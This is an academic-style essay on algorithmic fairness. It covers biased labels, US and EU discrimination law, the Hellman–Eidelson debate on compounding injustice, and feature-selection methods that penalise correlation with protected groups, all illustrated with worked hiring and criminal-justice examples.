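"This feature makes the model more accurate" can mean that it improves predictions of the recorded label or of the target. Analysts can usually measure only the first, but the argument about preventing mistakes needs the second. Writing the label as Y' = Y + B, as before, shows how the two are related for any rule f:

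E[(Y' − f(X))²] = E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2E[(Y − f(X))B] + E[B²]

The left-hand side is the error that training minimises, and the first term on the right is the error that matters. If B is random noise with an average of zero, unrelated to the features or the target, the middle term is zero. The last term is the same for every rule. In that case, the rule that best predicts the label also best predicts the target, so the argument for using more information still holds.

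Yes-or-no labels need a slightly different argument, because an error can only turn a yes into a no or the reverse. Suppose a clerk enters a random 10 per cent of all labels the wrong way round. Someone whose true probability of a yes is p then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p of being recorded as a yes. An 80 per cent chance becomes 74 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance becomes 26 per cent. The decision-maker has to move the cutoff, but the order of the candidates doesn't change.

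If the errors follow a pattern that the features can predict, the middle term is no longer zero, and a rule that reproduces the bias can have a lower training error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that an extra feature can then make predictions of the target worse. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) created such errors in seven datasets by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of a disadvantaged group, then tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. They found that biased labels combined with strong proxy features could produce far more discrimination than a shortage of training examples from the disadvantaged group, a problem that gets more attention.

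Rambachan and colleagues chose performance reviews as their example of a label because reviews are so open to bias, and they argue that even this bias gives a fair-minded employer no reason to change the predictor. The employer should predict the reviews as accurately as possible, using every feature including group membership, and then convert the predictions into estimates of productivity. A biased label is still worth using if it carries any information about the target. Even reviews that tended to rate good workers lower would be useful, because the employer could reverse the ranking.

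In the career-gap example, an employer can correct for the past bias if the model includes group membership. The managers hired every competent A, half of the competent Bs and nobody else. A model that predicts hiring from group membership and the career gap gives every A a 50 per cent chance and every B a 25 per cent chance, with or without a gap. An employer who knows what the managers did can double the figure for Bs, which gives the correct estimate of competence, 50 per cent, for everyone. If the model leaves out group membership, its predictions depend on the gap instead, and the employer can no longer correct them just by doubling the Bs' scores.

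But the employer has to know that the managers turned away half of the competent Bs, and the hiring records don't contain that fact. They show only that the managers hired a quarter of all Bs. Several beliefs about the managers fit this equally well, provided that nobody incompetent was hired:

| Share of competent Bs the employer thinks the managers hired | Implied share of Bs who are competent |
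|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 25% |

An employer who trusts the managers completely will conclude that Bs are half as likely as As to be competent, and more records of the same kind will never correct the mistake. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model, where the data alone cannot fully determine the target and the decision-maker starts with beliefs about how the label relates to it. Their theorem shows how to use these beliefs but does not supply them.

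Defenders of this view also suggest that an employer who suspects bias can set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, the Bs, since the model still ranks people correctly within each group. But that ranking can be wrong if past managers were more biased against some Bs than others. Suppose the managers hired only competent people. Among Bs who attended historically black colleges, 60 per cent are competent, but the managers hired only a fifth of the competent ones. Among other Bs, 40 per cent are competent, and the managers hired three-fifths of the competent ones. The model then predicts a 12 per cent chance of hiring for the first group and 24 per cent for the second, so it ranks the less competent group higher. Lowering the cutoff for all Bs doesn't change that order.

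The assumption needed to pass from label to target can therefore be stated exactly. A separate cutoff for each group is enough if, within the group, people with a higher expected label also have a higher expected target:

E[Y | x, g] = m_g( E[Y' | x, g] ), where m_g is an increasing function

If the bias also varies within a group, the decision-maker needs a separate correction for each kind of person. Either way, the correction requires evidence about how the labels came to differ from the truth.

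Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept much of this. They say that even the advice to use all the data "has its limitations", and recommend looking for a less biased label. For defendants awaiting trial, they prefer arrests for violent crime as the label to arrests for drug offences, because unequal policing distorts drug arrest records more. The racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches what victims report and what people admit in surveys. Loan default is an even better label, since a missed payment is close to what the lender wants to predict. Each of these recommendations rests on evidence from outside the training data, and the accuracy argument is strong when such evidence is available.

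### Job-relatedness in American law

American discrimination law was dealing with the argument that a feature's predictive accuracy justifies its use long before machine learning. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes treating people differently because of race or sex, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

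The Supreme Court established the disparate impact standard in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). From 1955, the Duke Power Company considered employees for promotion only if they had a high school diploma, which kept out most of its black workers. The Court ruled against the company regardless of its motives, because the diploma had little to do with performance in the jobs and employees without one had continued to do them satisfactorily. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the company could have kept the rule despite its effect if diplomas had been necessary for success at work. An employer therefore has to show that a criterion is related to the job, and showing that it is related to past promotions would not be enough.

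In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court examined what counts as evidence that an employment test is related to the job. Albemarle used general ability tests to choose workers for its better-paid jobs. Shortly before the trial, it hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The supervisors had compared workers two at a time and picked the better one, with almost no guidance on what "better" meant. The Court objected that nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging, or whether it was related closely enough to the work. It also objected that the study covered experienced white workers, while the company gave the tests to new applicants, many of whom were younger and not white.

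Albemarle had shown that its tests predicted Y', but the Court wanted evidence about Y. A firm that defends a feature by citing its importance in a model of managers' ratings offers the same kind of evidence as Albemarle did. *Albemarle* doesn't rule out such ratings altogether, and a firm that gave its managers clear and relevant criteria would be in a better position. Barocas and Selbst worry that courts might accept any correlation, but rejected applicants can cite *Albemarle* to argue against that.

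The law also restricts the remedies that supporters of the accuracy view prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues would give the model everyone's race and then set different cutoffs for different racial groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. If a decision-maker can neither include group membership in the model nor adjust the cutoffs, the advice to leave the predictor alone and fix the decision is hard to follow. Choosing which features go into the model may be one of the few options left.

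In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Associated Press reported that September that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that a software company can be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software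 discriminates. If the case reaches that question, Workday may have to show what its scores predict.

### Justification and data bias in EU law

The EU counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and passes a proportionality test. Eidelson distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of rules of this kind. The weaker form requires an organisation to show only that the criterion best serves its ordinary goals, such as efficiency. Accuracy in predicting the target would generally satisfy it. The stronger form requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm to the group, so a small gain in accuracy might not be enough. The EU proportionality test is compatible with the stronger form.

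Past salary, for example, can predict what pay an applicant will accept. Weerts and colleagues say that basing new pay on it could be indirect discrimination, because it carries the existing gender pay gap into the new job. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive goes further and forbids employers from asking applicants about their pay history. But courts might accept differences in education as a justification for a selection procedure, even where earlier discrimination helped cause those differences.

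EU courts have also been strict about automatic preferences for disadvantaged groups, which could make group-specific cutoffs hard to defend. Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting a biased measurement should not count as a preference. They cite the Dutch dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze had a duty to act.

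Article 10 of the EU's AI Act adds duties about the data themselves for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce those biases. A developer who used past hiring decisions as the label would therefore have to say what those decisions were meant to measure. Ceccon and colleagues complain that recent rules of this kind leave it "completely undefined" how developers should do this work in practice. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

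## Whether accurate predictions can still wrong people

The accuracy argument is weakest where the labels record prejudice. But a feature can also predict well because past injustice actually left some people with fewer skills, less money or worse health. A firm that uses such a feature judges people accurately, but Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that it may still have a moral reason not to use it.

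### Injustice that distorts data and injustice that data record

Hellman distinguishes two ways in which injustice gets into data. When managers rate women lower than men who do equally good work, the injustice is what she calls "accuracy-affecting," because the reviews understate the women's performance. Unequal school funding is a "nonaccuracy-affecting" injustice. It leaves some children less prepared for work, and a fair test of their skills measures this correctly.

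In the equation Y' = Y + B, biased reviews change the error B, while unequal schooling changes the target Y. Suppose one group's average rating at a firm is 10 points lower than another's, with 4 points due to managers' prejudice and 6 to skills that poor schools didn't teach. Replacing the ratings with a perfect measure of performance would shrink the gap only to 6 points. Hellman focuses on the injustice that better data would not remove, partly because she expects data collection to improve.

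Many computer scientists understand fairness as treating similar people similarly. An employer who rejects everyone with low skills meets that standard, regardless of why the applicants' skills are low. Hellman concludes that greater accuracy is worth having but can't be all that fairness requires.

### The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman's principle is that an actor has a moral reason not to do something that would compound an earlier injustice. An action does this if it meets two conditions:

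1. The actor engages with the injustice, by taking the injustice itself or its immediate effects as a reason for acting.
2. The action makes the harm to the victim worse or more lasting.

Other reasons can outweigh the reason not to add to an earlier harm. Hellman considers someone whose partner is abusive, perhaps because the partner was once abused. Leaving would add to the harm of that earlier abuse, but she thinks the danger of staying matters more. The partner's history still matters, and might be a reason to allow time to get help.

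Her main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. The abuse makes Amy more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge her more. Leaving her abuser would not lower the price, because women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. The case meets the first condition because the abuse is the insurer's reason for charging more, and the second because the higher price adds a financial loss to Amy's other injuries.

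Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, but she recognises that an insurer acting alone could lose customers. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 customers are abuse victims, and each adds $300 a year to expected claims. Spreading that cost over all customers adds $6 to each premium. A rival that charges the victims for their extra claims can then offer the other 980 customers lower premiums. A law that binds all insurers removes this pressure. Hellman cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

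Aliyah's case is closer to ordinary hiring. She went to an underfunded school in a poor neighbourhood and lacks skills that many employers want. An employer who rejects her does so because of her skills, not her school's funding. Hellman still holds the employer partly responsible for extending the injustice, though less responsible than the state. The missing skills are an immediate effect of the injustice, and the employer chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them.

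The employer also has good reasons to want skilled staff. Hellman accepts that her principle may therefore help only candidates who fall just short of their competitors. She thinks it explains why many people believe employers should favour slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups.

In the third case, Darnell wants a loan to buy a house. Employers have repeatedly passed him over because he is black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. The lender knows that judging people by income excludes many black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But these may also reflect discrimination, because low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit record, the stress of discrimination can harm health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

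Hellman wants lenders to keep using machine learning, which might find predictors less connected to past injustice. She thinks researchers must explicitly direct the program to look for them. The lender will lose little accuracy if good substitutes exist, and a sharp drop would show how much its predictions depended on the effects of injustice.

Darnell's case also shows a problem with the first condition. Discrimination reduced his pay, and low pay reduced his chances of marrying, so his marital status is at least two steps away from the original wrong. If that is still an "immediate" effect, so are a great many other disadvantages in an unequal society. Hellman calls her definition rough and does not say when an effect stops being immediate.

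She is clearer about how much a decision-maker has to know. A lender can't prove that sexism explains why women earn less than men, but having good reason to think so is enough. The reason to avoid the feature is weaker when injustice is less likely to have caused the correlation.

### Eidelson's alternative

Eidelson agrees that accurate selection can be morally troubling, but he thinks this is mainly because of its effects on society. His concern is "patterned inequality", in which members of a socially recognised group, such as a race or sex, are disproportionately among the worse off. He argues that this does more damage than an equally large inequality unrelated to group membership.

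One reason accurate predictions can still wrong people is that acting on a stereotype can make it true. If employers notice that race predicts skill, they may use race as a shortcut. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire the skills, and the correlation gets stronger. Segregation makes this worse, because one person's setback also deprives friends and neighbours of contacts and opportunities. Stigma reduces the sympathy that might lead others to help. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

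Accurate selection continues the pattern because people who have had fewer opportunities will on average be weaker candidates. Eidelson adds that imperfect prediction usually excludes disadvantaged groups more than perfect prediction would, because the best candidates in those groups look less promising in advance. This can happen with a feature that is equally reliable for everyone. In an invented example, a firm has 50 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B.

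| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be top performers | 34 | 16 |
| Have a strong CV | 40 | 10 |
| Top performers among those with a strong CV | 28 (70%) | 7 (70%) |
| Top performers among the rest | 6 (10%) | 9 (10%) |

With perfect foresight, the firm would hire all 50 top performers, and 32 per cent of its recruits would be Bs. If it instead hires the 50 people with strong CVs, only 20 per cent are Bs. It misses 9 of the 16 top performers who are Bs, but only 6 of the 34 who are As. Yet a strong CV predicts top performance equally well in both groups, and the firm has judged nobody by group.

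How the pattern arose does not matter to this objection. Eidelson says the case for reducing racial inequality would be just as strong if the same inequality had come about innocently. The objection depends on whether a change of policy would help. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new black borrowers lost their homes, the change might make the pattern worse. Eidelson would then prefer the original criteria, even though they produced a larger racial gap in lending.

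On Eidelson's account, patterned inequality therefore gives the rejected applicant no special complaint of her own. Anti-discrimination law gives her rights, in his view, because hiring her would improve the pattern. He believes that some discrimination wrongs individuals, for instance by failing to respect them as equals, but he treats that as a separate matter.

### Whether compounding injustice is a distinct wrong

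Eidelson suspects that Hellman's cases are persuasive for reasons other than the one she gives. Amy's insurer makes life harder for someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own, which would be just as true if an illness had raised her risk. Hellman allows that there may be a reason to avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice, but she is more confident about injustice. She describes Brett, a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison, and asks whether a parole board should count their crimes against him.

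The insurer's policy may also be objectionable because treating abuse as one more pricing variable can suggest that the company is comfortable with it. Eidelson argues that this kind of message can be troubling even when no earlier injustice gets worse. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about black candidates that holds only because of injustice to others. The decision doesn't compound an earlier wrong against her, but it seems objectionable in much the same way as the insurer's.

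Eidelson alters two of Hellman's examples to see whether anything is left once these concerns are set aside. In one, a state deciding which prisoners to release early uses a history of childhood abuse to predict reoffending. Eidelson replaces this history with a test for a personality trait that would predict violence even in a world without child abuse. One prisoner does badly on the test because abuse shaped his personality. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their circumstances and equally dangerous.

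In the other example, a business opens near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. Hellman says this compounds the injustice of the robbery only if the newcomer took the robbery or the resulting difficulties as a reason to open. Eidelson imagines a chain that opens wherever it finds unmet demand. The chain is responding to an effect of the robbery, but he thinks holding back would be charity, which the competitor has no right to expect.

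Aliyah's employer resembles the chain. It would want the same skills in a perfectly just world, and it takes no attitude towards school funding. If Eidelson is right, Hellman's principle may cover the use of abuse records but not of skill tests, criminal records or employment history, which are the kinds of feature that predictive programs often rely on.

In a published reply, Hellman agrees that patterned inequality is harmful and that people have an important reason not to entrench it, but she denies that this fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction. Eidelson reports that she still sees a wrong in compounding injustice, whatever the action expresses, and suggests that their intuitions may differ. He answers that, besides judging cases, one must ask whether the general principle is plausible.

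Hellman's view does poorly on that test. Her principle depends heavily on what caused a person's disadvantage, and she has not explained why an insurer should treat a risk due to violence differently from one due to disease. But Eidelson's view has a problem too. Aliyah may well feel that she has a complaint against an employer who harms her career because she had a bad education, but Eidelson's main argument is only that rejecting people like her is bad for society.

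In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen sides with the critics. He argues that some of the principle's appeal comes illegitimately from a related duty he calls the proportionality duty. In his view, people can compound injustice without disrespect, and the proportionality duty fully explains whatever is wrong when they do. In an unpublished manuscript that Eidelson cites, he similarly contrasts Hellman's duty with a duty not to add to the harms of people who are already unjustly worse off.

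Others disagree about whether the procedure itself is at fault. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that relying on algorithmic systems is procedurally unjust against a background of structural injustice. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, holds instead that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across demographic groups, and he sets separate requirements for distributive justice. The firm that hired by CV would pass his procedural test, since a strong CV meant a 70 per cent chance of top performance in both groups. On his view, any complaint about hiring so few Bs would have to be about distribution.

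The disagreement remains open. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness, which cites work from as late as 2025, describes Hellman's and Eidelson's positions without endorsing either.

### Accurate features with an unjust history

Hellman and Eidelson would often, but not always, object to the same feature. The table applies their views to four people whom an employer rejects on accurate information.

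| Reason for rejection | Compounds an injustice (Hellman) | Sustains racial or sexual inequality (Eidelson) |
|---|---|---|
| A black applicant lacks skills because of an underfunded school | Yes | Yes |
| A white applicant lacks skills because of an equally underfunded school | Yes | No |
| A woman is too short for a job as a prison guard | No | Yes |
| A white man lacks skills because of a childhood illness | No, unless the principle extends to misfortune | No |

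The prison guard example comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court recognised a claim of sex discrimination over minimum height requirements. Women's shorter average height isn't the result of a wrong done to them, so Hellman's principle doesn't apply, as she acknowledges. Eidelson can object to the requirement because it keeps women out of a traditionally male occupation.

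The two views also call for different evidence, and a feature's importance score provides neither kind. Evolv's commuting distance was accurate but linked to race. Hellman would want to know why black workers lived further from their jobs, because if housing discrimination was a likely cause, employers had a reason not to use the feature. Eidelson would want a forecast of how dropping the feature would affect black applicants. An employer could run the model with and without commuting distance, count how many more black applicants it would hire without it, and consider whether they would benefit.

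Neither view forbids every such feature. Hellman's earlier paper, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, draws on the idea that an employer still discriminates if its system "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present". The statement she quotes makes an exception for what safety and efficiency require. A hospital could therefore insist on surgical skill even if unjust schooling had kept some applicants from acquiring it. A shop would find it harder to justify rejecting a cashier over a small difference in test scores.

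### Mayson's argument about prediction

Mayson argues that all prediction carries past inequality forward, and thinks that removing features because they have an unjust history is mostly futile and sometimes harmful. If the records show more arrests among black people than white people, any competent method will predict more arrests among black people. The features that predict arrest will also correlate with race, because arrest does, so an analyst who removed them all would have little left to predict with.

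Removing race itself from a model can make it overstate the risk posed by black people. Mayson once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where the police arrested black men "all the time for trivial things" and hardly ever arrested white men. Three past arrests therefore indicated very little about a black man but a good deal about a white man. Suppose that 800 black men and 200 white men have three arrests each, and that 20 per cent of the black men and 50 per cent of the white men go on to commit a serious crime. That is 260 of the 1,000 men, so a model that uses arrests but not race gives every man a risk of 26 per cent, which is too high for the black men and far too low for the white men.

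Mayson reports that developers of risk scores have found, in several datasets, that past misdemeanour convictions or arrests were less informative about black defendants than white ones. The usual response is to drop the feature. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, for example, replaced past arrests with past convictions, although this made its predictions less accurate overall. Mayson points out that the loss of accuracy may mostly harm black communities. She would rather let a model give arrests different weight depending on race.

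Mayson also warns that if poverty and segregation really do make a certain crime more common in one racial group, a tool that ignores the difference will miss more of the crimes that members of that group commit. Most crime takes place within racial groups, so many of the victims will belong to the same group. She insists that such differences reflect social conditions and not any innate tendency to commit crime.

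She proposes changing what officials do with the predictions. A court that identifies a high-risk defendant usually responds with detention or closer supervision, but it could offer support instead. If a court detains someone because of the effects of a deprived childhood, it adds to the harm. If it offers housing or treatment because of those same effects, it does not add to the harm, so the second condition of Hellman's principle is not met. Using a feature with an unjust history might therefore be objectionable in one decision and welcome in another.

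### When the labels are also wrong

The disputes over compounding matter less when the labels are inaccurate. Hellman says a police force that relies on arrest data compounds the injustice of its past policing, and that reducing the measurement error would help avoid this. A defender of accuracy wants the same correction, because the error makes predictions worse. In the example of the 10-point ratings gap, both want to eliminate the 4 points that came from prejudice. They disagree only about the other 6, which reflect a real difference that Hellman sees a reason to discount.

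The case against the program at St George's therefore doesn't depend on Hellman's principle, and Eidelson's objections to her don't apply to it. He focuses on accurate predictions but accepts that biased data cause a significant part of the disparities between groups.

Scholars disagree more when nobody can repair the labels. Rambachan and colleagues would still use a biased label if it carried some information about the target. Mayson thinks data that don't reliably represent the event of concern should not guide decisions at all. She objects to adjusting them by guesswork because the size of the distortion is rarely known. Hellman's principle doesn't support either position outright, because it supplies a reason that the decision-maker must weigh against the prediction's value.

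Many features reflect both kinds of injustice. A postcode may predict arrest partly because police patrol the area heavily and partly because poverty has led to more crime there. Mayson concedes that it will sometimes be impossible to tell how much of a disparity comes from each. An analyst then can't know how much of the objection to using the postcode is about accuracy and how much rests on the more contested claims about compounding injustice or patterned inequality.

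## The view that a feature may stay if its weight is corrected for group membership

If an analyst can't tell how much of a postcode's predictive power comes from unequal policing, keeping the postcode may carry old bias into new decisions, but discarding it may remove accurate information. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, warn that discarding features linked to a protected group loses information the model needs. They and other computer scientists instead keep such features but limit each one's influence according to how closely it correlates with group membership.

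The usual tool is a correlation penalty, a term that lowers a feature's score or weight, or a model's objective, in proportion to its association with the protected attribute. In a simple version, the analyst calculates

score = importance for the recorded label − k × association with the group

for each feature, and keeps the features that score above zero. The number k sets the strength of the penalty.

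### A certificate and a career gap

The managers at the firm discussed above hired every competent A, half of the competent Bs and nobody else. Career gaps were more common among Bs but had nothing to do with competence. Suppose some applicants also hold a professional certificate (not the training certificate from the earlier example). Among As, 50 per cent of competent applicants and 10 per cent of incompetent ones hold it. Among Bs, the figures are 90 and 50 per cent. The managers ignored this certificate, and within each group it is unrelated to career gaps.

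| | Certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 (300 A, 700 B) | 1,000 (700 A, 300 B) |
| Competent | 70% | 30% |
| Hired | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The certificate is a good sign of competence, though the hiring records understate how good. To score the two features, the analyst can use the size of each one's correlation with hiring and with group. The results are

career gap: 0.155 − 0.6k

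certificate: 0.207 − 0.4k

If k is below 0.26, the firm keeps both features. If k is between 0.26 and 0.52, it drops only the gap. Supporters of the penalty hope for this result, because the gap's importance came from group membership, while the certificate reveals competence. Above 0.52, the firm drops the certificate too.

### Fair feature selection

At the credit-reporting company Experian, Jones, Hickey and colleagues built a version of this approach, which they describe in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020). They call it fair feature selection and meant it as a simple baseline, similar to what analysts in industry might try.

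1. Rank the features by how well they predict the label, using three methods. Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. An F-test checks whether the feature's average differs between people with different labels. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, supplies its own importance scores.
2. Combine the three rankings with weights of 0.15, 0.15 and 1. The random forest therefore accounts for about 77 per cent of the total.
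3. Put group membership in place of the label and repeat the first two steps. This time, a feature does better the less it reveals about the group.
4. Mix the two results with a dial, λ, that runs from 0 to 1, and keep the features at the top of the list. Jones and colleagues kept 8 or 12.

The mixture is

(1 − λ) × (rank for predicting the label) + λ × (rank for not predicting the group)

At λ = 0 only the label matters, and at λ = 1 only the group does. This follows the paper's text, but its pseudocode applies λ to the label, which reverses the meaning of the two values.

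Because the method only ranks features against each other, it ignores how large the differences between them are and can't show that a feature is too bad to use. In the hiring example, the certificate predicts hiring better than the career gap does and reveals less about group membership. A firm that keeps one feature will therefore keep the certificate at any setting of the dial, and a firm that keeps two will keep both.

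Jones and colleagues compared 28 combinations of models and fairness methods on seven datasets. They found that fair feature selection did about as well as other methods that alter the data before training. They also applied the American four-fifths rule, a rough test that requires the selection rate for the less favoured group to be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. Ordinary models nearly always failed it. On most datasets, the best model that passed was two to four percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On data about who survived the Titanic, where sex mattered a great deal, it was 13 to 16 points less accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels.

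The idea is still in use. *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025), which is partly about credit, describes putting an "unfairness weight" on features that contribute to disparities between groups.

### Separate scores for accuracy and discrimination

Scoring features one at a time can miss what they predict in combination. The career gap alone does not predict competence. But among certificate holders, 76 per cent of those without a gap are competent, compared with 66 per cent of those with one. This is because holders with a gap are mostly Bs, and the certificate is weaker evidence of competence for Bs (64 per cent of holders are competent) than for As (83 per cent).

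Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, deal with such connections by scoring sets of features. The accuracy score for a set is the information about the label that the analyst would lose by removing the set while keeping group membership and all the other features. The discrimination score multiplies three quantities:

- the information about the label that the set shares with group membership
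- how much the set reveals about group membership
- how much it reveals about group membership among people with the same label.

If any of these is zero, so is the discrimination score. A feature that has no bearing on the label, or that differs between groups only because the label does, therefore escapes the penalty. Shapley values then turn the scores for sets into one accuracy score and one discrimination score for each feature. The final score is

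accuracy − α × discrimination

where α plays the part of k. Khodadadian and colleagues tried this on COMPAS data from Broward County, with 5,334 black and white defendants and re-arrest within two years as the label. The last column below gives the value of α at which each feature's final score falls to zero, worked out from their results.

| Feature | Accuracy | Discrimination (millionths) | Score reaches zero at α of about |
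|---|---|---|---|
| Charge degree (misdemeanour or felony) | 0.002 | 1.4 | 1,200 |
| Gender | 0.004 | 1.7 | 2,500 |
| Age | 0.018 | 6.1 | 2,900 |
| Number of prior offences | 0.036 | 5.0 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay | 0.018 | 2.3 | 7,900 |

Charge degree is removed first, even though it has the lowest discrimination score, because it adds so little accuracy. Prior offences are kept much longer despite having the second-highest discrimination score. This order is reasonable if re-arrest is a good measure of reoffending. The paper treats re-arrest as the "true label", but unequal policing may account for part of the accuracy score for prior offences.

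### Limits on the model's output

An analyst can also leave the list of features alone and restrict the model's output. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, do this for models that multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and select everyone whose total is above a cutoff. If θᵀxᵢ is person i's total, zᵢ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and z̄ is the average of z, they require that

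−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c

The middle expression is the covariance between group membership and the model's output. The model is trained to find the most accurate weights that keep this covariance within the limit c. With c = 0, the two groups must have the same average score. Zafar and colleagues point out that this amounts to adding a penalty to the training error. Training requires data on people's groups, but the finished model makes its decisions without that information.

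Zafar and colleagues wanted to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but selection rates are hard to work with in training because they don't change until somebody crosses the cutoff. In tests on 45,222 census records and 41,188 bank customers, tighter limits on the covariance did bring selection rates closer together, often with little loss of accuracy. But they had no formula relating the covariance to selection rates, and the rates can still differ when the covariance is low.

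In the hiring example, suppose the firm fits a linear model to its hiring records by minimising squared error. With no limit, a certificate adds 0.25 to an applicant's score and a career gap subtracts 0.21. With c = 0, a certificate adds 0.27 and a gap subtracts 0.18. The average score is then the same for As and Bs, but the gap keeps most of its weight, though it is irrelevant, because the penalty on it cancels the advantage that Bs get from the certificate. If the firm picks the 380 applicants who have a certificate and no gap, it selects 240 As and 140 Bs. The selection rate for Bs is 58 per cent of the rate for As, which fails the four-fifths rule. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) compares the true disparity between groups with Zafar's substitute for the same set of models.

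Zhao and colleagues adapt the method for organisations that have no record of people's groups. They penalise the correlation between the model's output and features known to track the group, while still using those features as inputs. They prove that if a feature has a correlation of r with the group, and the output has no correlation with the feature, the output's correlation with the group can't be larger than √(1 − r²). This limit is weak unless r is close to 1. For the career gap, r is 0.6, so the output could still have a correlation of up to 0.8 with group membership, though Zhao and colleagues note that the true figure is usually lower.

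### Weights in a measure of similarity

Another group of methods starts from the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. Somebody then has to define "similar". Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, describe a measure of the distance between two people, x and x′:

d(x, x′) = ( Σ φᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p), with φᵢ = 1/|rᵢ|

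Here rᵢ is feature i's correlation with the protected attribute, and p is a setting the analyst chooses. The more strongly a feature correlates with the protected attribute, the less it adds to the distance. In the hiring example, the career gap has a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the certificate has a weight of 2.5. Two applicants who differ only in a career gap therefore count as more alike than two who differ only in the certificate, so the model's outputs for the first pair are allowed to differ less.

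These weights don't depend on past hiring decisions, so prejudiced managers can't distort them. But the weights don't reflect relevance either. If birth month has a correlation of 0.01 with group membership, its weight is 100, forty times the certificate's. This may do no harm, since birth month doesn't help the model predict, but the measure restricts a useful feature far more than a useless one. The formula is also undefined if a correlation is exactly zero. Wicker and colleagues used a different measure in their own experiments. They trained a model to predict group membership from all the other features, and their measure ignores the differences between people that this model relies on.

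In *B-Fair*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) correct the features themselves before comparing people. They estimate how each feature varies from place to place and subtract the part that location explains. In a simplified version, someone who earns £30,000 where the average is £25,000 would be treated the same as someone who earns £60,000 where the average is £55,000, because both earn £5,000 more than their local average. Jafta and colleagues want the comparison to reflect merit instead of geographic advantages. That works if location only distorts the measurement, but if schools in one area teach more, the correction also removes a real difference in skill.

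### Why biased labels cannot set the strength of the penalty

All the methods that trade accuracy against group association have a setting, such as k, λ, α or c, that somebody must choose. Analysts usually choose such settings by trying several values and checking which predicts best on past cases they held back. That would defeat the purpose here, because the career gap and the certificate both help predict whom the managers hired, so the best predictions would come from keeping both and setting k to zero.

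The analyst cannot work out the right k from the hiring records in any other way either. The table shows three accounts of what the managers did, all of which fit the same records of group, career gap, certificate and hiring.

| How the managers chose | Features that predict competence by themselves | k that keeps only those features |
|---|---|---|
| They hired the competent applicants and nobody else | Career gap and certificate | Below 0.26 |
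| They hired every competent A and half of the competent Bs | Certificate | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| They favoured As and certificate holders, although the certificate has no bearing on the job | Neither | Above 0.52 |

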